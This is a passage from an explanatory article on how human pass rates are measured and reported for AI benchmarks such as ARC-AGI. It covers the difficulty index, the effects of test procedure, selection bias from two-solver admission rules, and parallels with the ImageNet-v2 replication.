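# Human pass rates as a measure of AI benchmark difficulty, and what a fall between versions means

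## What a human pass rate is and what it is used for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with scoring rules, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmark designers also give the tasks to people. The human pass rate is the share of those attempts that succeed, on a single task or on the whole set. It appears in papers and on leaderboards as evidence that a test is fair, as a measure of its difficulty, or as the "human level" that a model is supposed to reach. A benchmark's human baseline is whichever human figure it compares models with.

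These uses call for different numbers, and leaderboard labels often don't make clear which number is shown. The best example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019 and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now maintains.

### Attempts, averages and panels

A task is the unit that a benchmark marks as solved or unsolved, such as a question, a puzzle or a whole game. An attempt is one test taker's go at one task, but a benchmark needs a rule for what counts as one. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) counted any viewing of a task that lasted more than five seconds. For the next version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counted only play sessions of more than 30 actions and less than 30 minutes. Someone who opened a task and left after ten seconds without trying it is therefore recorded as a failure in the ARC-AGI-2 data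 but excluded from the ARC-AGI-3 data.

Benchmark papers also use "attempt" for each answer that a test taker submits. Under pass@k, which uses this narrower sense, a test taker passes if any of k answers is correct. The choice of k can change the pass rate substantially. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave online workers up to three answers per puzzle on the harder public half of ARC-AGI-1. Average success rose from 47.8% with one answer to 60.2% with two and 64.2% with three. The second answer corrected roughly a quarter of the failures, and the third corrected about a tenth of those that remained.

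Once several people have tried several tasks, there is more than one way to boil the results down. Suppose five people each try the same five tasks (the data are invented):

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | 3 of 5 |
| Ben | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | 2 of 5 |
| Chloe | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | 2 of 5 |
| Dev | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | 3 of 5 |
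| Eva | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | 3 of 5 |
| **Solvers** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 of 25 |

The average human score is the pass rate of individual participants, averaged over tasks or attempts. In the table, it is 13 out of 25, or 52%. The panel score is the share of tasks solved by at least a set number of people in the group, usually one or two. Every task in the table has at least two solvers, so the panel score is 100%, even though nobody solved more than three tasks. If the threshold were three solvers, the panel score would be 40%, because only Tasks 1 and 4 have at least three.

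The average also depends on how it is calculated. If ten more people try Task 1 alone and nine of them solve it, 22 of 35 attempts have now succeeded, which is 63%. Averaging the five tasks' separate pass rates instead gives 53%. Both are valid, but the first gives more weight to tasks with more attempts, and Task 1, which is easy, now has the most.

Unlike an average, a panel score also depends on the size of the panel. If each person has an even chance of solving a task and works independently, two people will both solve it 25% of the time. With ten people, the chance that at least two solve it is 1 − 11/1024, or about 99%, even though the task is no easier. The same gap appears in LeGris and colleagues' data, where about ten people tried each task and were allowed three answers. The average score was 64.2%, but 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person.

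### The difficulty index

Psychologists and examiners were computing pass rates for single questions long before anyone tested a language model. In classical test theory, which treats a person's score as a true score plus random error, the difficulty index of an item is the proportion of test takers who answer it correctly:

p = (number who answer correctly) / (number who try the item)

Task 1 in the table has an index of 0.8, and Task 2 has 0.4. The name is confusing because a high value means an easy item. *From Model to Classroom* (2025), a study of machine-written exam questions in Portuguese, reports 1 − p instead so that larger numbers mean harder questions. Other writers call p "item facility" or "item easiness".

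A low p can mean that an item is hard or that it is flawed. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a guide for health and social researchers, lists a wrongly coded answer, ambiguity and confusing language among the possible reasons for a low value, and treats such a value as grounds for rewriting or dropping the item. Testers therefore also check item discrimination, which measures whether people who do well on the rest of the test tend to get the item right. Stronger test takers usually do better than others on a hard but sound question, but if the answer key is wrong, they may do no better or even worse.

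The index p also depends on the group tested, so it changes when different people answer the same question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) computed p for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using 66 models from before November 2023, and for MMLU-Pro, its deliberately harder successor, using 72 models from after June 2024. A substantial share of the MMLU-Pro items were very easy for the newer models. The study warns that the two sets of values are not comparable, so this result is not evidence that MMLU-Pro is the easier exam. Human pass rates have the same weakness whenever two versions of a benchmark use different testers.

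Item response theory is a partial remedy. It jointly estimates each test taker's ability and each item's difficulty, so testers can compare items even when not everyone answered all of them (*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, 2025). However, it needs many responses, and most human studies of AI benchmarks report plain proportions. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues used the share of participants who got a task fully correct as an "empirical difficulty index".

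### Three uses of the same figure

The most modest use of a human pass rate is to show that a task can be done. If a person with no special preparation solves a puzzle, a model's failure on it can't be blamed on the puzzle being unsolvable. Showing this takes very few people. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people tested the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. A panel score, which counts a task as solved if anyone on the panel solves it, is the right statistic for this purpose because the claim is only that somebody can do the task.

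One person's success can show that a task is solvable, but a task that nobody solved may be solvable too. LeGris and colleagues found five tasks in the harder public half that none of their participants solved, and they point out that this shows only that nobody in a group of about ten managed it. Some successes are also stronger evidence than others. A person who fills in a whole grid of coloured cells correctly has almost certainly understood the rule. But if nine people guess blindly on a multiple-choice question with six options, at least one will be right about 81% of the time, so a single correct answer proves very little.

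Designers also use pass rates to compare the difficulty of tasks or sets. The panel score is nearly useless for this. In the invented table, it is the same for Task 1, which four people solved, and Task 2, which two people solved. The difficulty index distinguishes the two tasks, and Chollet and colleagues used it to sort ARC-AGI-2 tasks into public, semi-private and private test sets whose mean human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point, so that a model's score on one set would be a fair guide to its score on another.

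The human pass rate gets most of its public attention as a threshold for models to exceed. This use requires better data than any other, because it involves a claim about what people in general can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposed framework for judging how close AI systems are to human ability, specifies a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It also specifies that they work under the same conditions as the models, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Few human baselines meet that standard.

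Even with perfect data, someone has to choose which score counts as human-level. A model that solves four of the five invented tasks beats every person in the table but scores below the panel as a group. One could call that result superhuman or subhuman without misstating any number. The ARC Prize competition set its grand prize at 85%, which is far above the average score that LeGris and colleagues measured and well below what their participants solved collectively. That is a reasonable target for a contest, but it does not correspond to a typical person's score.

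### Easy for people, or hard even for experts

The meaning of a low human pass rate depends on what the benchmark's designers were trying to build. ARC-AGI aims for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. SimpleBench follows much the same principle, with 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social cues and other everyday matters, some of them trick questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page gives a provisional human baseline of 83.7%, from nine people who answered some of the questions. ARC Prize (2025) therefore overstated the contrast when it launched the second version of ARC-AGI and said that all other AI benchmarks test "PhD++" skills.

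Results on benchmarks of this type are interesting because ordinary people succeed where expensive models fail. A low human pass rate weakens that contrast. If half of the people fail too, the designers have to work out whether the tasks are ambiguous, the instructions poor, the participants bored or the puzzles simply difficult. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page describes the tasks as trivial for humans. That description is hard to reconcile with an average that stays below 65% even after three answers, though it would fit the two early testers well enough.

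GPQA and FrontierMath, by contrast, are meant to have a low pass rate among the general public. GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, selected partly because skilled people from outside the field got them wrong. FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. If members of the public scored well on either benchmark, that would be a sign of a problem. On leaderboards for such benchmarks, "human" usually means an expert.

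These tests can still contain faulty questions. When even experts in the right field miss a question, it may be extremely hard or the official answer may be wrong, and the pass rate alone is not enough to tell which. ARC-AGI has a small advantage here, since anyone who sees the correct grid can usually check it against the examples.

### What the ARC-AGI tasks look like

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) is a puzzle made of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The test taker sees typically about three pairs of grids in which an unstated rule turns the left grid into the right one, then gets a new left-hand grid and has to draw the matching right-hand grid exactly. The official rules allow two attempts. The puzzles should require no language or factual knowledge, only notions that children pick up early, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

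A typical rule in the 2019 set is a single transformation, such as objects falling down. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines rules within a task. In one of its tasks, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. Some tasks have two or more test grids, and Chollet and colleagues counted a solution as fully correct only if the solver got all of them right.

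ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo action and a click on a chosen cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

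A game counts as solved only if a player completes every level the first time they play the game. This makes each task much larger than a single grid and the pass rate much stricter. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 14 plays and two solves for the public game bp35. Eight of the other players cleared six to eight of the nine levels but still count as failures.

ARC Prize presented ARC-AGI-2 as harder for AI "while maintaining the same relative ease for humans". In its launch table, the human panel's score rises from 98% on the first version to 100% on the second, while the human average falls from 64.2% to 60%. Much of that fall comes from the number of answers allowed, because the 64.2% figure from LeGris and colleagues allows three answers and their figure for two is 60.2%. No such correction is available for the third version. ARC Prize again describes it as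 100% solvable by humans, yet in its table of the public games, players finished 145 of 342 plays, or about 42%. The advertised human score has risen to 100% and stayed there, while the share of individual attempts that succeed has fallen. Harder tasks, a stricter definition of success or a different group of testers could each produce that pattern.

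## How the test procedure changes the human score

Changing the test procedure can move a human score by ten or twenty percentage points even when the tasks stay the same. The procedure includes how researchers recruit and pay participants, how much time and how many attempts they allow, and what interface and instructions they provide. Most benchmark papers give little detail about any of these.

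### Four human scores for the same pictures

The most direct evidence comes from visual question answering, in which a person or a model looks at a picture and answers a question about it. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 96 questions from each of ten existing question sets, 960 in all, and reduced each to a choice between the right answer and one wrong answer. They showed the picture either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for eye movements, or for as long as the participant wanted. They presented the question either only after the picture or both before and after it.

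In total 153 people took part: 100 online, 20 in person and 33 in an online follow-up. Every question appeared in every condition, so the choice of questions can't explain the differences between conditions. The 100 online participants scored as follows:

| Condition | Picture visible for | Question shown first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | No | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Yes | 68.7% |
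| Free viewing | As long as wanted | No | 75.8% |
| Guided search | As long as wanted | Yes | 81.0% |

Guessing gives 50% here, so people in the best condition were nearly twice as far above chance as people in the worst. Having time to look raised scores more than knowing the question did. Knowing the question added 5.2 points when people could take their time and 1.8 when they couldn't. The gap between the glimpse and guided-search conditions ranged from 6.7 to 24.4 points, depending on the benchmark.

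Kang and colleagues ran 20 vision-language models, which take both images and text, on the same questions. Thirteen beat the people who got an 80-millisecond glimpse, but only six beat the people doing guided search. Whether the other seven of the thirteen are "better than humans" depends on the viewing condition. The glimpse is an unfair baseline for a model that gets the whole picture and the question together. Free viewing is a more plausible baseline, but people still scored about five points lower with it than with guided search.

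The answer format affects scores at least as much. In the follow-up, participants answered 192 of the questions with all the original options, usually about four, and accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, partly because lucky guesses were less likely. Participants still scored higher with guided search than with a glimpse, by a similar margin.

Three of the ten question sets came with a published human accuracy. In Kang and colleagues' best condition, people scored 87.5% on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match captions to pictures, close to the published 89.5%. They scored 82.5% on MMVP, against a published 95.7%, and 60.6% on V\*, which asks about details in high-resolution images, against a published 98.95%. These comparisons are rough because the published scores cover the full benchmarks in their original formats. But having only two answer options should have made V\* easier,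 and people still did little better than guessing. Kang and colleagues suspect that some of the details were too small to make out on a fixed-size display without zooming. If so, the low V\* score is mostly due to the display.

Kang and colleagues also checked how 101 papers introducing visual question-answering benchmarks reported human performance. Fifty-two gave no human baseline. Of the 49 that did, 28 didn't say how many people they tested. One paper stated a time limit, and one (V\*) gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, but readers can't reconstruct what the testers did.

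### Crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1

The H-ARC study by LeGris and colleagues is much better documented, but its results still leave room for interpretation. LeGris and colleagues collected data on the harder public half of ARC-AGI-1 from 946 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers first had to solve a tutorial puzzle and pass a quiz on the instructions. Each then got five of the 400 puzzles at random. They had up to three attempts at each puzzle, and the interface told them after each attempt whether their answer was right. There was no time limit per puzzle, and the average session took 29 minutes.

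About a quarter of these workers (242) left before finishing, and 13.3% of the expected results are missing. If people tended to leave when they were stuck, the average of the remaining results is too high. LeGris and colleagues therefore calculated bounds for the reported average of 64.2%. They assigned random puzzles to fill each dropout's gaps, counted them all as failures, and repeated this 1,000 times, which gave an average of 55.9%. Counting them all as successes gave 68.9%. They consider both extremes unrealistic.

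Counting one answer instead of three reduces the lower bound to 41.6%, which widens the range further. The score for the same people on the same puzzles can therefore be anywhere from 41.6% to 68.9%, depending on how many answers count and what one assumes about the people who left.

Scores also varied widely around the average. About a third of workers solved every puzzle they tried, while 16.7% solved none. Each worker tried at most five puzzles, so luck accounts for some of this variation, and some workers may not have tried very hard. LeGris and colleagues say that their averages describe a typical Mechanical Turk worker at the pay offered, and that different pay, time pressure or recruitment might change them. They are more confident in the near-perfect panel score because it concerns what people can do at all.

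LeGris and colleagues published a version of the study in the journal *Scientific Data* in 2025. Its abstract describes the work as a dataset and omits the average scores that the 2024 preprint gave at the start.

### Who takes the test, and for what pay

In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same 75 puzzles from the easier public half of ARC-AGI-1. Forty people recruited through a university job board solved 89.5% of the puzzles on average, while 220 Mechanical Turk workers solved 80.1%. Both groups were aged 18 to 35 and had three attempts at each puzzle, with feedback.

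The university recruits may have been better at puzzles than the crowd workers, but the two groups also worked under different conditions. An experimenter supervised the university recruits over a video call, and they received a flat $30. The crowd workers worked unsupervised for $5 plus 10 to 20 cents per solved puzzle, so a perfect performance earned at most $20. They also had to switch between one screen with the examples and another with the drawing grid, whereas the university group saw both at once. Any of these differences could have contributed to the nine-point gap, and the study wasn't designed to separate them.

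Neither group is the representative sample of educated adults that *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for. The paper specifies educated adults because real-world tasks draw on knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, often through schooling. Its framework would then report the percentage of the sample that a model outperforms. This is more informative than a single human baseline because it distinguishes beating the median person from beating 99% of people. Even a representative sample would produce a low baseline if the participants were bored and made little effort.

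Testing several distinct groups is a cheaper option. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, recruited high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. Each group had only 12 people, enough to reveal a large difference but not a modest one.

Evidence on how pay affects human scores is limited. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to raters' overall results. On items that an AI model had got wrong, which were also harder for people, the bonus seemed to raise accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, though this result was only just statistically significant. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking AI-generated suggestions, found signs that annotators did their best with or without performance-based pay. Neither study used ARC-style puzzles, where workers on a flat fee may be more tempted to give up,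 so the two studies are weak grounds for ignoring pay.

Commitment and practice may matter more than a small bonus. In *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*, 30 crowd workers averaged about 77% on a face-recognition task. The researchers brought back four of them for about 8,000 trials each, and those four scored around 91%. They may have been unusually good or unusually willing to begin with, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

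### Time, attempts and interface

A time limit can lower a score by rushing people. It can also keep them from reaching some tasks, which lowers the score if those tasks count as failures. Ahn and colleagues gave people two hours for 75 puzzles, or 96 seconds per puzzle. Only 55.5% of the crowd workers got through at least 70. The 80.1% average covers only the puzzles each person completed, so counting unreached puzzles as failures would have lowered it.

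As the session went on, the crowd workers started drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate. Ahn and colleagues mention fatigue and falling motivation as possible reasons. LeGris and colleagues had cut their own sessions from ten puzzles to five partway through their study to reduce dropouts.

Extra attempts reliably raise human accuracy. In Ahn and colleagues' crowd-worker group, it rose by 13.3 points with the second answer and another 4.0 with the third, and H-ARC shows a similar pattern. But the benefit depends on feedback. People who learn that their first answer was wrong can look for a different rule, but if they have to submit two answers together, they must guess where the first might fail. Giving people and models the same k in pass@k therefore makes the test equal only if both get the same feedback. Even then, people can waste attempts. Early in their study, LeGris and colleagues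 noticed that about 8% of wrong second and third answers repeated an earlier one, and they changed the interface to prevent this.

Most human failures probably came from missing the rule rather than from careless errors in drawing a large grid cell by cell. Among Ahn and colleagues' crowd workers, a puzzle's difficulty had no significant relationship with the size of its grid (r = 0.05) or the number of edits it needed (r = 0.12). LeGris and colleagues found no relationship between difficulty and output size in the harder half of ARC-AGI-1, and only a weak one in the easier half.

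The interface also includes the tools that testers can use. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that should be easy for people, allowed its human testers pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. It banned calculators, web search, character counters, and copy and paste, because the models had no tools either. Lifting that ban could change the human score considerably on a counting or copying task.

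### Whose results count

Researchers almost always discard some sessions, for good reasons. In their follow-up, Kang and colleagues removed a participant whose median response time was a tenth of a second and whose accuracy was close to chance. In the main online study, they rejected and replaced 33 of the 153 people who started because they hadn't finished within 140 minutes. (This 153 is unrelated to the study's total of 153 participants.) The time limit may have excluded slow, careful people as well as distracted ones.

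Excluding participants for low scores is riskier. Ahn and colleagues excluded 13 of their 233 crowd workers for solving ten puzzles or fewer. This probably removed people who weren't trying, along with anyone who tried but found the puzzles very hard. If all 13 had scored zero, including them would have lowered the average from 80.1% to about 75.6%, so the exclusion raised the average by at most about 4.5 points. Response times and attention checks are safer criteria because they identify careless participants without using their scores.

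### What reporting standards ask for

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for a good benchmark, one of which is including a human performance level. As the V\* example shows, a human score is of limited use without details of how it was measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a more detailed standard for what AI companies should disclose when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities.

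To meet STREAM's minimum standard for a human baseline, a report must give the number of participants, their qualifications and scores, the time they were allowed and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how participants were recruited and motivated, describe any important differences between the human and AI tests, and give a measure of statistical uncertainty and the time a typical question took. A company that reports no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

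McCaslin and colleagues draw heavily on a 2025 paper about human baselines by K. Wei and colleagues, including its advice to choose the sample size with a power calculation, which works out how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. They also point out that poorly motivated participants produce an artificially low baseline, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. On an ordinary capability benchmark, an artificially low baseline makes the model look more capable than it is.

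STREAM covers reporting, not the quality of the study, so a company could earn full credit by honestly describing a poor baseline. That would still improve on current practice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable gaps. The problem extends well beyond biology. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects documentation for 635 benchmarks, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information they looked for.

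### How much ten people can show about one task

STREAM's request for a measure of uncertainty matters most for single tasks, because so few people usually try each one. Suppose that ten people attempt a puzzle and five solve it. The observed pass rate is 50%, but another ten people from the same pool might easily have produced three successes or seven. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying pass rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For small groups, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

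[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.5 and n = 10, the numerator is 0.692 ± 0.365 and the denominator is 1.384, which gives 0.50 ± 0.26, or 24% to 76%. An exact binomial calculation gives a wider interval, 19% to 81%.

A puzzle that five out of ten people solve could be fairly easy or quite hard. If eight out of ten solve another puzzle, its Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%, which overlaps too much with the first puzzle's interval to say with confidence which puzzle is easier. Even if none of ten people solve a puzzle, the underlying rate could be as high as 28%. Narrowing the interval to about ten points either side of 50% takes nearly 100 people per task, and no study of the full ARC-AGI-1 set has come close to that number.

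Small groups also make tasks look more varied in difficulty than they are. If every puzzle in the harder half of ARC-AGI-1 had the same true pass rate of 64%, groups of ten people would still produce observed rates with a standard deviation of about 15 points. LeGris and colleagues observed a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The puzzles do differ in difficulty, but by less than the observed rates do, and some of the highest and lowest rates are due to chance.

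An average over hundreds of tasks varies much less. Dividing 22.8 points by the square root of 400 gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, which puts the 95% interval around the H-ARC average at roughly 62% to 66%. This rough calculation treats the puzzles as independent, although each worker tried several. The bounds for dropouts are 13 points apart, about three times the width of that interval. Recruiting more workers in the same way would narrow the interval but would not reduce the uncertainty from dropouts.

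Luck in individual pass rates becomes a problem when designers use those rates to choose tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* had four people try each of 315 candidate tasks, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. The designers kept only tasks that at least three of the four had solved, and further selection reduced these to 136. On those, 90.8% of the same people's answers were correct. Much of the rise presumably comes from removing hard or faulty tasks, but some tasks will have been kept because the four people who tried them happened to be strong solvers. A new group would probably score somewhat below 90.8% on the same tasks.

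## How human results decide which tasks enter a benchmark

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 also use human results to choose their tasks, usually with about ten testers per task, compared with four for *Humanity's First Exam*. Each has a solvability rule, which admits a task only if at least two people succeed at it, but the two benchmarks define success differently. The designers then report the same results as evidence of how well people do, and using them for both purposes can distort the human score.

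### Choosing the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles

Chollet and colleagues wrote more puzzles than they needed, because adding one to a testing session cost little and they expected to discard many. They also drew on unused puzzles from earlier versions. In all, people attempted 1,417 candidate puzzles. They kept a puzzle if at least two people independently solved at least one of its test grids within their first two attempts.

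Under that rule, a puzzle with two test grids could qualify even if nobody solved both, and about a third of the tested puzzles had more than one grid. Chollet and colleagues later added a check in which two independent testers completed every puzzle in the evaluation sets. They don't make clear whether these testers were new or came from the original panels, and the check is a second test only if they were new.

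Reviewers then compared the surviving puzzles and removed near-duplicates, meaning pairs that a single program would probably solve. Puzzles that most people found easy went into the public training set of 1,000 tasks. The rest supplied three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. The claim that at least two people solved every task is reliable for those 360 tasks, but not for the training set, which Chollet and colleagues acknowledge was not fully tested on people.

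### Repairing the ARC-AGI-3 games

*ARC-AGI-3* includes a game only if at least two out of about ten people finish every level on their first play. If a game has six levels and each stops a fifth of the players who reach it, only 26% of players will finish.

A game that fails the test goes back to its developer. The designers check how many players completed each level and watch replays to see where people got stuck. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a consistent drop at one point often indicates an unclear mechanic or an unintended jump in difficulty. Repairing such a game makes sense because a player who gets stuck on an obscure control hasn't necessarily failed at reasoning.

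Retesting also gives a game another chance to pass by luck. If 10% of people can finish a game, it has about a 26% chance of passing with ten testers. If the developer makes changes that don't help and retests it on ten new people, the chance of passing at least once rises to 46%, and a third round raises it to 60%. Most revisions presumably do help, so these figures are an upper limit on the role of luck, which was probably smaller.

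The designers tested 414 candidate games and kept 135. Some of the other 279 may be early drafts of games that eventually got in, so these counts don't show that two-thirds of the designs were too hard for people.

### What two solvers out of ten guarantee

Suppose that a share p of the population can solve a task, and ten people drawn at random try it independently. The chance that nobody solves it is (1 − p)^10, and the chance that exactly one person does is 10p(1 − p)^9. In every other case the task gets in:

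P(admission) = 1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9

The table gives the result for several values of p. The last column shows the ten testers' average recorded pass rate on admitted tasks, which is p[1 − (1 − p)^9] divided by the chance of admission.

| True pass rate | Chance of admission | Average recorded pass rate if admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 21% |
| 10% | 26% | 23% |
| 20% | 62% | 28% |
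| 30% | 85% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |

The rule almost never rejects a task that half of people can solve, and it usually rejects one that only 5% can. Between those rates, chance strongly affects the result. The rule will reject more than a third of tasks with a true pass rate of 20%, although many people could solve them, and accept about a quarter of tasks with a true pass rate of 10%.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection to the ARC-AGI-2 rule. By its reading of a chart from Chollet and colleagues, over 300 candidate puzzles had fewer than two solvers. The post argues that if every candidate had passed, that would have been good evidence that the designers reliably write puzzles people can solve, but that with so many failures, a good number of the candidates were probably borderline and some of those will have got in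 by chance. This seems right, though the chart can't show how many got in that way.

If exactly two of ten people solve a task, we can be 95% confident that at least about 4% of similar people could solve it. This modest guarantee applies to a single task considered on its own. Among hundreds of candidates, a few with even lower pass rates are likely to be accepted.

A task is more likely to pass when more people test it. Chollet and colleagues report that between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task. The public ARC-AGI-3 game bp35 had 14 players. If only 10% of people can finish a game, the chance that at least two testers finish it is 26% with ten testers and 42% with 14.

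The rule also doesn't remove ambiguous puzzles. The LessWrong post suggests that some ARC-AGI-2 tasks may have several equally valid answers, only one of which is in the official key. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks are ambiguous and gives this as one reason for allowing two attempts. If a puzzle has three equally good answers, a perfect solver with two attempts will match the key two times out of three. With ten such solvers, the puzzle would pass the rule more than 99.9% of the time.

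### Why new testers may do worse

A task enters the benchmark only if at least two of its ten testers solve it, so a task with a true pass rate of 10% gets in only when its testers score 20% or higher. On average, the testers who admit such a task record a pass rate of 23%. Ten new testers would average 10%, and there is a 74% chance that too few of them would solve the task to admit it.

The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller, because easier tasks don't need luck to be admitted. In an invented pool of 300 candidates, 100 have a true pass rate of 10%, 100 have 40% and 100 have 70%. On average, the rule admits about 26, 95 and 100 of them. The true average rises from 40% in the pool to 50% among the admitted tasks because the rule removes most of the hardest ones. The recorded average is 52%, and the extra two points come from luck and would disappear with new testers.

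Something similar happened with ImageNet-v2, a 2019 attempt to recreate ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Crowd workers picked out the photographs that matched a given label, and the designers selected photographs by the share of workers who picked them. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the selection using five of the workers who had judged each photograph and held back the rest. The five workers' judgments overstated the true share, as measured by the held-back workers, by two to three points.

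For ARC-AGI-2 the direction of the overall bias is less certain, because the designers also moved easy puzzles into the training set, which adds a second bias that partly cancels the first. Some of those puzzles will have looked easy only because their testers were unusually good. Other puzzles will have stayed in the evaluation sets because their testers did unusually badly, and new people would do better on them.

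The obvious remedy is to choose tasks with one group of people and measure the human score with another. A cheaper option is to use the existing data but count a person's result on a task only if at least two *other* testers solved it, so that the person's own success doesn't affect whether the result counts. This shrinks the sample and slightly changes the mix of tasks, but it removes the bias from the two-solver rule.

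### Why the panel score is always 100%

If a benchmark keeps only tasks that at least two people solved, 100% of its tasks will have at least two solvers, however many candidates the designers rejected. The figure would be 100% even if the average person failed most of the remaining tasks. A panel score of 100% on two successive versions is therefore no evidence that they are equally easy for people.

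The designers can reply that they wanted to show that untrained members of the public could solve every task in ARC-AGI-2 within two attempts, the same limit models get. They can say they never needed the panel score to measure difficulty. This is a good defence, because people did solve the tasks, even though the tasks were chosen for that reason.

Lucky wins would weaken this defence, so the ARC-AGI-3 designers tried to rule them out. They ran software that chose moves at random, aiming for levels it would beat at most once in 10,000 tries. They also required that a million random moves fail to beat any level after the tutorial. Someone who finishes a whole game has therefore almost certainly worked out how it works.

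Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to select what to study and then to draw conclusions about it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns that this distorts statistical tests. But *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that using data twice isn't always a mistake, and quotes an earlier definition under which the problem arises when the result depends on the selection criterion. Choosing benchmark tasks by their human results may therefore make a claim like "23% of people solve this task" inaccurate, but it doesn't affect the claim that somebody solved the task.

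That defence doesn't support claims that the games are easy, however. *ARC-AGI-3* calls its two-solver requirement the minimum "easy for humans" threshold, but a game can meet it even if eight out of ten people fail. Like bp35, the public game sp80 had only two solvers, from 12 plays in ARC Prize's data. People can solve both games, but calling them easy is an exaggeration.

### Sorting tasks into matched sets

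Chollet and colleagues kept the mean human accuracy of the three ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets within one percentage point of each other. Developers can study the public set, so a much higher score there than on a hidden set might mean that a model has benefited from seeing the tasks or similar ones, but only if the sets are equally hard.

Sets with matching human averages can still differ in difficulty. With about ten testers per task and 120 tasks per set, the difference between two sets' averages has a standard error of about two points, so the recorded averages can agree to within one point while the true averages differ by two or three. Two sets can also have the same average but a different spread, for example if one consists of tasks of medium difficulty and the other of very easy and very hard ones.

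ARC Prize says it also used existing AI results to calibrate the sets, and it expects the scores of a model that hasn't overfitted to differ by less than one point between them. This may be reasonable for the average over many models, but it is far too strict for a single model. Each task is worth 0.8 points, and a model that solves about half of the tasks could easily score five points higher on one set than on another by luck alone.

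A subtler problem arises when the tasks in different sets come from different sources. The best-documented example is ImageNet-v2, which was meant to match the original collection on the share of workers who picked each photograph, using about ten workers per photograph. Image-recognition models still scored 11.7 points lower on the new collection, which was puzzling if the photographs were equally clear.

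Engstrom and colleagues showed that the new photographs did not match the originals as closely as their scores suggested. The new photographs came from a pool of raw search results that was worse on average than the original collection, so a high score among them was more likely to be due to luck. They compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins and a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. A few fair coins will come up heads ten times in a row and appear to match the rigged ones, but flipping them again reveals the difference.

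Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurements, showing each photograph to 40 new workers. The new collection had originally scored slightly higher than the old one, 73% to 71%, but this time it scored lower, 80.7% to 85.2%. Better screening of workers may explain why both figures rose, but not why the order reversed. After correcting for the bias, the researchers estimated that only 3.6 points of the models' 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

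ARC-AGI-2 could have a mild version of this problem. Chollet and colleagues preferentially put newly written tasks into the private sets, while already public tasks stayed public. If the new tasks were harder on average, those that matched the old ones in testing would be more likely to have had lucky testers, and the private sets would be slightly harder than they appeared in human testing. The effect may be negligible, and measuring it would require retesting. Since the private sets may be slightly harder, a small gap between a model's public and private scores is weak evidence that the model has overfitted.

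The ARC-AGI-3 designers made the 25 public games easier than the 110 private ones for both people and AI systems, so the human pass rate is probably higher on the public games. They also wanted the private games to involve different mechanics, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for them by studying the public ones.

### Keeping the questions that outsiders get wrong

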